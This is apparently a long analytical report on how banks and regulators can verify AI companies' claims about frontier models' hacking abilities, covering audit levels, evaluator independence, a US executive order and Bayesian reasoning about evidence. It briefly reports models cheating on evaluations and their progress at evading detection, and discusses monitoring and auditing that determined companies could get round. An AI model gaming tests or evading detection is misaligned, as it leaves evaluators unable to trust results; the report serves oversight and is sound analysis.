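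*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) describes a system of linked records for computer hardware tests. The system ties every number in a report to the observation behind it, and a reader can check the whole record offline without trusting whoever produced it. It also checks some calculations with a random test that catches a wrong answer with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ after k rounds, so ten rounds would miss about one error in a thousand. No similar formula can check a hacking attempt, though a tester can often replay the exploit. Linked records also can't reveal a run that the company never recorded, which is another reason to announce the number of runs in advance.

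Special hardware could prove which model an evaluator tested. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. The processor signs a statement of what code it has loaded, and an outsider can verify the signature, though the proof depends on the chip maker's security. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this method to an AI system that assesses grant applications.

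For frontier models, this work is at an early stage. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried such an arrangement with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and finds that 15 already have commercial building blocks. They work only if the company running the model cooperates. For now, these tools can expose careless record-keeping and later edits to records, but a determined company could still get round them.

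### What more runs would buy

At the $5,000 to $10,000 that Aldasoro and colleagues estimate for one attack run on Mythos Preview, AISI's usual ten attempts on one range would cost $50,000 to $100,000 before staff. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did in April, the Wilson interval narrows like this:

| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Cost before staff |
|---|---|---|---|
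| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% | $50,000–$100,000 |
| 30 | 9 | 17% to 48% | $150,000–$300,000 |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% | $500,000–$1,000,000 |

Spending ten times as much narrows the interval to a little more than a third of its original width. The first 20 extra runs narrow it by about 18 percentage points, and the next 70 narrow it by only about 13 more.

Whether extra runs are worth the cost depends on the claim. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can take over the network at all. Extra runs are most useful when the model keeps failing. After no successes in 10 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 28%, while after none in 100 it is unlikely to be above 4%. An attacker with a 4% chance per attempt would still have a nearly 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost per success as well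 as the success rate. For Mythos Preview in April, the expected cost per success is about $17,000 to $33,000 at Aldasoro and colleagues' prices.

A hundred runs on one cyber range measure a model's performance only on that range. Ten runs on each of ten different networks would use the same number of tokens and show how much the result depends on the target, which a bank with an unusual network needs to know. But the evaluator would have to build the other nine networks, which may cost more than the runs.

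The actual token cost is probably much lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 per run. At that rate, a hundred runs would cost about $17,000, so cost would be a poor reason to stop at ten.

### How much an audit can establish

An evaluator can follow this whole procedure and still not know whether the developer ran other tests that it didn't disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the company as well as its models, and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on the findings. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

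| Level | Time and estimated cost | What an auditor could conclude | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Standard tests of one system found no sign of a given dangerous ability | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
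| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to evade them | Entirely new ways of cheating |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

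The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for Anthropic's April claims. An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests, much as AISI did, but takes most of the company's statements on trust. An AAL-2 auditor also repeats a sample of the company's internal tests and can detect whether the company picked the favourable ones. Such an auditor could have drawn a random sample from the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported, which would have been far better evidence than the 198 that the company's contractors reviewed first. No audit at any level would measure how many flaws the model misses in a bank's own code, because these audits assess the developer's safety and security.

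According to Brundage and colleagues, practice at the end of 2025 fell well short of this. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when they tested and what they published. Most assessments were one-off, so companies changed their systems afterwards without a new review. System cards sometimes didn't name the outside testers, and Mythos Preview's card didn't name its cyber testers. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and would gain from more auditing, but the shortcomings they describe match what happened in April.

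### Can rigour keep up with the releases?

AI companies now release models so often that a thorough evaluation may be out of date by the time it is published. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so if a developer releases a new model every month, the audit will describe a model that customers have stopped using. In that case, a quick, rough test of the current model could be more useful than the audit.

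Standing access would remove some of the delay. The developer and the evaluator can agree on contracts, security rules and technical connections once, so that testing starts as soon as a new version exists. Charnock and colleagues also recommend common standards and a named contact at the company, which would shorten the negotiations, but none of these measures would make the tests faster.

Evaluators can also report in stages, as AISI did for Mythos Preview in April and May. An early report can be sound if it covers a few tasks, shows wide intervals and gives a date for the fuller one. The danger is that people keep quoting the first number. AISI reports that France's AI evaluation institute advises testers who are short of time to work out first which decision the result has to inform.

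Continuous testing runs an automated set of tasks on every new version, and a large change in the score triggers a deeper review. Brundage and colleagues also propose that each finding lapse automatically when the model, its safeguards or the way the company offers it changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how big a change should count. Automated tasks have the usual weaknesses of benchmarks.

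The objection is therefore right that no one can repeat the full procedure for every release. Evaluators could run private automated tasks each month and use the expensive parts, such as security teams and human trials, only once or twice a year or when a clearly stronger model appears. This schedule would suit a bank deciding whether to rely on a product, because the bank can keep using a tested version for as long as the developer offers it. It would help less with judging threats, because attackers can use a new model as soon as they get access to it.

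## Who can validate the claims, and how independent are they?

Government institutes, non-profit groups, commercial testers, security firms and universities all test how well AI models can hack. They all need the developer's permission to test a model that runs only on the developer's computers and is not on general sale. They differ in who pays them, who decides what they publish and how much of their work a bank can see.

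| Tester | Who grants access | Who pays | Who decides what to publish | What a bank can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | The developer | British taxpayers | The Institute, though its terms with developers are mostly private | Scores, numbers of attempts and often costs, but not the tasks |
| US government centre (CAISSI) | The developer | US taxpayers | The Commerce Department and, since June, White House officials | Very little since June |
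| METR | The developer | Donors | METR, at least once with the developer's approval | Detailed reports, mostly on general software work |
| Irregular | The developer | AI developers, among others | Contract terms are not public | Scores and a few findings |
| Security firms | The developer, or nobody if the model is on sale | Their own customers and investors | The firm | Selected results, often from a firm with a product to sell |
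| Universities | The developer, or nobody if the model is on sale | Grants, plus free use of some models | The researchers | The test itself and many of the logs |

### Testers outside the US government

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to a fully independent evaluator. It designs and runs its own tests, earns nothing from the companies, and reports failures as well as successes. It has also published awkward findings, including how often the companies' models tried to cheat and how its own July test went wrong.

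AISI's weak point is that it cannot force developers to give it access, so a developer that disliked one report could withhold its next model. The contracts for such access are rarely public, as Brundage and colleagues note, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may delay an AISI report or ask for changes. The British government also wants these companies' investment, and it has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services. Nothing suggests that this has affected AISI's results, but a bank would expect a private tester to declare that kind of interest.

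METR, the non-profit that could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. Readers can't check whether OpenAI changed anything. METR is also less useful to a bank than its reputation suggests, because its best-known measure covers general software work, not hacking.

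Irregular works for AI developers, so some of the companies it tests are also its customers. A tester that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Banks know this problem from credit ratings, which bond issuers usually pay for. Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra did include weak results, such as the model's lack of progress at evading detection, so there is no sign that Irregular publishes only what suits OpenAI.

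Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies for conflicts like these. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also call for a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the financial auditors of American listed companies. None of these remedies would help with access, and an unpaid tester would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company that supplies the model.

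Security firms such as XBOW and Aisle don't need the developers' money, but both sell their own systems. Their agreement that a good system can make up for a cheaper model is therefore weaker evidence than if one of them sold models.

University researchers disclose the most about their work, and a bank's engineers can rerun ExploitBench on any model they can use. But Anthropic appears to have run the trials behind the Mythos Preview results in both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and the models that universities can test without a developer's help are rarely the ones that alarm bank supervisors.

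### The US centre and its agreements

CAISI, the US body that searched its own test logs for cheating, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

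A month later the public reports largely stopped. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that administration officials told the centre to pause them while the government carried out a new executive order. The pause was not complete, since the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, about a week after the Journal's story. No comparable report on an American model appears to have followed, so a bank that read only the centre's recent work would learn nothing about the risks of the American models it is more likely to buy.

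The centre has also lost much of its distance from the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the Journal, Cairncross was one of the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing.

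ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, adds that the centre has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Critics told the Associated Press they fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others argue that a closer tie to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. More money would improve the tests, but it would not make it easier for banks to see the results.

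Even before these changes, the centre had two jobs that can conflict. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and its tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. It doesn't depend on any developer for income, but it belongs to a government that wants American developers to win, and a bank in London or Frankfurt may weigh that differently from one in New York.

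### The June order and the classified test

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order that led to the pause. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers and a classified set of benchmarks for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The benchmarks were to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

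A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered, and the director of the NSA decides. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

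The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not from the public release, as news reports often say. If the order had been in force in April, the window for Mythos Preview would have closed before JPMorganChase received the model, and officials would have had a say in which banks came next. The length was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that a rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is far more than the week that AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is a maximum, and a developer can offer less.

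The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order "voluntary in form" (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026), and the qualification is fair. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls. The government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they returned to the market. Developers that saw this happen to a rival may not feel free to decline a review.

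Two other parts of the order received less attention but may help banks more directly. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. CISA was to help smaller institutions, including community banks, get access to security tools and, where appropriate, to covered models. A bank's engineers can check a confirmed flaw in software they run, but they can't use a classified score.

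The administration finished the framework on time and discussed it with the large AI companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already seen a draft and sent joint comments, at least one of which the White House accepted. So three of the companies whose models the government would test helped shape the rules, which their customers could not read.

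On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework and wanted to know which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office had since declined to hand over key documents. His office therefore influences what the public learns from both the classified process and the older, unclassified centre.

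### Can a bank use a secret result?

PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated companies may come to treat the federal review as "a seal of inspection". The review gives a bank's purchasing staff a simple question to ask suppliers, "Has the government tested it?", and a yes sounds impressive.

The order's threshold identifies models that are unusually good at hacking, so a "covered" model is one the NSA considers more dangerous than the rest. The order contains no pass mark, and the designation is not a judgement about whether a model is reliable enough for a bank to use.

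A short calculation shows how little a completed review might be worth. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 70% chance that a model suits its purpose. Let a be the share of suitable models that complete the review, and b the share of unsuitable ones that do. The bank's revised estimate is then:

0.7a / (0.7a + 0.3b)

If a is 95% and b is 90%, the estimate rises from 70% to only 71%. If the review stopped most unsuitable models, so that b was 20%, the estimate would rise to 92%. These figures are invented, and a bank can't replace them with real ones because the test, the threshold and the results are secret. The first case is probably more realistic, since the review doesn't test whether a model is suitable for a bank and the order gives officials no power to reject a model.

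A designation would be more useful for judging a threat. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and doesn't sell AI models, so its view that a model had crossed a serious threshold would be good evidence of which way the danger is moving, though not of how large it is for one bank. But the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and it doesn't mention banks. A bank can't conclude anything from the absence of a designation, because the model may have fallen below the threshold or the developer may never have submitted it. The framework also reportedly leaves out open models.

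Some of the secrecy is defensible. Campus Technology points out that a detailed public benchmark could give attackers a roadmap. Secrecy also helps keep the test tasks out of models' training data, and it lets the NSA build tasks from techniques and flaws that it could not describe in public. A company may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if nothing about it will leak.

These arguments justify hiding the tasks, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding which models the government tested, when it tested them and what it concluded. AISI keeps its cyber ranges private and still publishes how often each model completes them. Officials could answer that a developer could aim just below a published threshold, and that concern has some merit. They could also argue that thieves could use published results to choose which model to steal, but that argument is weak because OpenAI itself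 announced that its Astra models had reached "Critical".

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" can't govern such an important technology. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the order, argued against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone.

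The Treasury helps run the classified process, and one of its bureaus, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises the national banks. As a compromise, supervisors with security clearance could read the full results and tell banks in general terms which models to prepare for. Banks would still have to take the conclusion on trust, but it would come from an authority responsible for the safety of banks, not the success of an AI company. The order neither requires nor forbids this.

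### Can the government itself check the companies?

Geller (2026) brought wide attention to a survey published in September, but the article's headline, *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say*, is stronger than the survey's finding.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American national security specialists. Of the 350 invited, 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July, and 87% of those respondents had worked for the US government. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and participants' suggestions, and acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who already see AI as an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, supported the work.

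The finding about verification comes from optional written answers to a broader question about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. The researchers used a language model to help identify themes, then read the answers in full. They describe "a further cluster" of people who pointed to the government's inability to test systems for itself, but don't say how many. One respondent complained of "no independent capacity for evaluation", and another called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality".

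The survey's respondents, choosing from a list, most often picked slow responses (59%), laws and regulations (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%) as the main gaps in defending against AI threats.

The complaint that the government has no capacity is literally wrong, because the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations before most people answered the survey. But the centre's budget and recent history fit a weaker complaint, that its capacity is too small and too dependent on the companies. The survey shows that some experienced officials distrust the government's ability to check AI companies, but it can't show that most do. It also provides no evidence about the NSA's process, which was unfinished when the survey closed.

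### What the law requires and what companies have promised

Experts in the same survey were much clearer about wanting rules. Of the 42 who answered its cybersecurity questions, 93% favoured mandatory regulation of AI's cyber risks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Few such rules exist, and hardly any require testing by outsiders.

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them with simulated attacks, but lets the developers do this themselves. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that break the rules on these models.

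The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds a commitment to use independent outside evaluators, and it includes offensive hacking among the risks they should examine. The two main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Signatories rely on the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so their commitment is more than a promise. Their full reports go to the EU's AI Office, but a bank may see only a summary.

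California's SB 53, which lets the state fine developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Their reports on new models must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer that used no evaluators could comply by saying so. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a bank slightly more reason to believe the most serious claims in a system card.

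New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach and doesn't require outside tests either. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The Act places the new AI oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises many banks, so the same department could see both a developer's disclosures and how banks use that developer's models.

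The other arrangements are all voluntary, including the US centre's agreements and the June framework. In September President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but ABC News reports that his administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, is the broadest international pledge so far. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The pledge sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and each company decides for itself when testing is appropriate. The United States,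 China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts may be more useful to banks than the tests, since news of a serious incident is valuable even without a test score.

The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would seek it during its 2027 G20 presidency (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). It would cover independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach the two countries that matter most, neither of which joined the Paris Call. To improve on "where appropriate", the compact would have to specify who carries out the checks, whether a developer can refuse them, and who may publish the results.

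## What may a bank conclude from evidence that shows direction but not size?

Few laws require AI companies to let outsiders test their models, so for now a bank has to act without an independently checked estimate of the threat it faces. Most of its evidence is directional, which supports conclusions about which way the threat is moving but not about how large it is or how it applies to a particular bank.

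There is now strong evidence that AI is making attacks cheaper and faster. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy network, while its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time, at a median cost of $168. A bank can safely plan for that trend to continue for a while.

A bank's capital planners have to estimate how likely a serious breach is in a given year and how much it would cost. Suppose a bank puts the chance at 2% and the loss at $500 million, which gives an expected loss of $10 million a year. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the examples that follow.) Evidence that attacks have become cheaper is a reason to raise the 2%, but it is consistent with both 2.2%, which would make the expected loss $11 million, and 10%, which would make it $50 million.

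The bank also can't use the fall in the price of attacks to work out the rise in breaches. Cheaper attacks probably mean more attempts, but software makers are also fixing more flaws, so a smaller share of attempts may succeed. If attempts tripled and the success rate fell by two thirds, the number of breaches would stay the same.

Official language can make a judgement about direction look like an estimate of size. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. That range describes how sure the agency is that this increase will happen, so a bank would be badly wrong to enter 80% in a loss model as its chance of a breach.

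Figures about banks are rare. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), an article for risk managers, gives some from Synack, a security-testing company. Synack found 6% fewer flaws at its financial customers in 2025 than in 2024, but the share it rated high or critical rose from 28.6% to 31.4%. The number of these serious flaws therefore rose from about 980 to about 1,010, a tiny increase that came before Mythos Preview.

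### How far a published claim should move a bank

A bank that can't estimate the size of the threat can still judge how likely a particular claim is to be true. For example, a fairly sceptical bank might think there is a 30% chance that the best models can take over a corporate network without human help. An AI company then announces that its model can do this.

How much the announcement should matter depends on how likely the company would be to make it in each case. Suppose it would publish with probability 0.9 if the claim were true. It might also publish if the claim were false, because it gains from an alarming result and can choose which runs to describe, so suppose that probability is 0.6. The bank's belief becomes:

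0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

Now an independent tester reports the same result from its own test. Suppose it would do so with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false:

0.39 × 0.8 / (0.39 × 0.8 + 0.61 × 0.1) ≈ 84%

The company's announcement multiplies the odds that its claim is true by 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6), and the confirmation multiplies them by 8 (0.8 divided by 0.1). If the company would have published the same thing whether or not it was true, its announcement would multiply the odds by 1, and the bank should ignore it.

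Two sensible banks can read the same documents and still disagree, because they started from different probabilities. A bank that began at 10% would end at 57% after both pieces of evidence, and one that began at 60% would end at 95%.

The 84% also applies only to the claim that the tester checked. If the tester used a simulated network with no security team, the bank has learned little about networks that have one, and it can't conclude that a model has an 84% chance of breaking into the bank.

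### Several reports, one test

Suppose two public authorities then issue warnings that cite the tester's result. The bank's belief should stay close to 84%, because the authorities would probably have cited the result whether or not it was right, so the warnings add almost no evidence once the bank knows about the test. If the bank treated each warning as another confirmation and multiplied the odds by 8 each time, it would wrongly reach 99.7%.

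Much of the official evidence on AI and hacking relies on the same tests. Aldasoro and colleagues took their test scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 from AISI, so their bulletin doesn't independently confirm AISI's results. The NCSC published its December warning on the day AISI announced the Zero Energy result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that this result is what the NCSC called "a significant step up in cyber capability". AISI had accidentally given the models too much access in that test, so anyone who treats the test and the warning as separate evidence counts the same error twice.

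Repetition can sometimes add evidence. The NCSC reviewed the network's design and deals with real attacks, so its agreement reflects some expert judgement. If the agency would be 1.2 times as likely to endorse the result if the claim were true as if it were false, a bank that is 84% confident in the claim should raise its confidence to 86%.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system. Its report *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) concedes that there are few data on real-world use, but calls the available evidence "broadly consistent and corroborative". That phrase refers to evidence that models can find many flaws, a good share of them severe, and the board has a case because XBOW and Irregular ran separate tests on different targets from AISI's. The evidence that models can take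 over a whole network comes from fewer testers, and mostly from AISI. A bank can check this by tracing each report back to whoever ran the model.

### One belief, different decisions

The same level of belief in a claim can justify one decision and rule out another. Suppose faster patching costs a bank $2 million and avoids $40 million of losses if the claim is true. Patching is then worth the money if the bank thinks the claim has more than a 5% chance of being true, because 5% of $40 million is $2 million.

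Suppose the bank could replace its human security testers with a model. This would save $1 million if the claim is true and lose $20 million if it is false, because the model would miss flaws that the testers would have caught. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the bank gains on average only when p is greater than 20(1 − p), or above about 95%.

| Evidence so far | Belief | Expected gain from faster patching | Expected gain from replacing testers |
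|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $10.0 million | −$13.7 million |
| The company's claim | 39% | $13.7 million | −$11.8 million |
| One independent confirmation as well | 84% | $31.5 million | −$2.4 million |
| A second, separate confirmation | 98% | $37.1 million | $0.5 million |

Faster patching was worth paying for before the company announced anything. The bank also had no reason to wait for the independent test. If the tester had failed to confirm the claim, the bank's belief would have dropped from 39% to 12.5%, and faster patching would still have been worth the money. The result couldn't have changed the other decision, since even a confirmation would have left the bank's belief well below the 95% that decision required.

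Independent tests are worth most for decisions that fall between these two. Suppose that replacing an old payment system costs $20 million and avoids a further $40 million of losses if the claim is true. Replacement is worthwhile if the claim is more than 50% likely to be true, so the bank should hold off at 39% and go ahead at 84%. On these figures, the tester has a 37% chance of confirming the claim, and going ahead would then gain the bank about $13.5 million on average. The test is therefore worth about $5 million to this one bank. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and many banks could share that cost.

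For simplicity, the example uses one claim for every decision, which makes replacing the testers look better than it should. A model's success at attacking a simulated network is weak evidence of how many flaws it would miss in a bank's own code. The bank should therefore consider it much less than 84% likely that a model could do its testers' job until it has evidence about that job.

The $40 million is also a size, so directional evidence can't establish it. The bank has to estimate it from its own records and scenarios. That estimate could be far too high without changing the decision to patch faster, because at 39% belief, faster patching pays as long as it avoids more than about $5 million in losses. The cost estimate could also be wrong, since Bailey warned that hurried patching can cause outages. If outages added $6 million to the cost, faster patching would pay only at a belief above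 20%, and the company's unconfirmed claim would still be enough to justify it.

### What supervisors advise, and on what evidence

Supervisors have mostly told banks to fix flaws faster, watch suppliers more closely and practise recovering from an attack. These steps are worth taking even if a bank has little confidence in the reported results.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, which regulates how financial firms behave), the Bank of England and the Treasury gave this advice in a joint statement on 15 May. In June, International Monetary Fund staff made a longer case in a note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). The Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues followed in July. At the end of August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators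 internationally, published a letter from its chair, Bailey, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. An FSB press release (2026) sets out his main points.

| Source | Some of its more distinctive advice | Evidence it cites for the threat |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | Check insurance; consider automated defences | No tests or data |
| Adrian and colleagues | Divide networks so that an intruder can't spread | Anthropic's figures, AISI's tests, data on real attacks |
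| Aldasoro and colleagues | Coordinate the search for flaws in shared software | AISI's tests, token prices, records of flaws and breaches |
| FSB | Governments should support safe release of models | None in the press release |
| NCSC | Expose less to the internet; patch within hours | AISI's Zero Energy test |

The British joint statement makes the boldest claim with the least support, which is that current models already exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and do so faster and at lower cost. AISI's published results made the claims about speed and cost plausible, but the claim about skill was too broad, because Mythos Preview completed the simulated corporate network in only 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's April test. The thin evidence did little harm, because the statement also says that it introduces no new expectations, so firms that followed it were doing what existing rules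 already required.

Adrian and colleagues offer much more evidence, though its quality is mixed. They repeat Anthropic's claim about thousands of severe flaws without mentioning that the company had partly projected the total. They also warn authorities against relying too heavily on benchmark scores or developers' own certifications. They worry that this would lead authorities to underestimate the models, whereas most sceptics fear that it would lead them to overestimate the models.

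Some of the data on real attacks come from CrowdStrike, a company that sells security software. CrowdStrike reported that activity by attackers who use AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. Some of that rise may come from existing attackers who started using AI, which would raise the figure even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. CrowdStrike also found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to the rest of a network. This average is more useful to a bank, which can compare it with its own security team's response time.

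According to a footnote in the IMF note, the vast majority of these attacks used no malicious software and moved through authorised routes. *When machines attack* (2026), a September paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, describes unpatched software as the leading entry point in many incidents, which seems to conflict with the footnote. Both can be true if attackers enter through a software flaw and then use stolen passwords. In that case, a model's skill at writing exploits, which most of the benchmarks measure, affects only the first part of an attack.

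The IMF note also charts how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its public disclosure, and that time has fallen sharply since 2018. Part of the fall may not be real. If the chart groups flaws by year of disclosure, its 2026 figure can include only flaws exploited within a few months, because slower exploits haven't happened yet.

Some of the evidence doesn't have a clear direction. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the shares of several cybersecurity companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Investors apparently thought AI would make those companies' products obsolete. A growing threat should increase demand for security products, so the fall in share prices is poor evidence that the threat is growing. Aldasoro and colleagues also mention a more optimistic explanation, that banks and other customers may become better at defending themselves.

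The bulletin is more convincing on why supervisors should get involved. A bank that finds a flaw in shared software protects every other user but pays for the whole search, so banks will tend to search too little. Likewise, if replacing the $20 million payment system also saved other institutions $40 million, it would be worthwhile for the financial system above 25% belief, although the bank alone should wait until 50%. A supervisor can therefore reasonably ask banks to act on weaker evidence than they would need for themselves.

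News reports made the FSB's warning sound stronger than it was. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, reads it as a ranking of every threat to financial stability. The FSB's press release calls cyber risk "the most immediate concern" in a passage about frontier AI, so the phrase more naturally means the most immediate of AI's risks. The release also warns about government debt, private credit and borrowing in the stock market.

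*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". This is his most useful request because a bank can act on it without knowing how likely such disruption is. For example, it can rehearse the loss of a shared cloud provider and find out how long it would take to restore payments.

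American supervisors have been less specific. On 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said "we know" that Mythos Preview speeds up the search for flaws. In the remarks Kutler and Weldon quote, she cited no test and gave banks no new instructions, but promised that regulators would keep refining their approach. By October, regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were examining banks' use of AI, recovery plans and suppliers more closely, according to IBTimes UK's *Regulators Ramp up Scrutiny on Banks* (2026).

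*When machines attack* finds that financial authorities are generally strengthening their existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. Its summary concludes that the new models "materially increase the likelihood of breach" but doesn't quantify the increase.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real attacks are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's benchmark. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the agency's post on the subject (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), traces the attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses that let a model run hacking tools by itself. Their makers originally intended them for authorised security tests.

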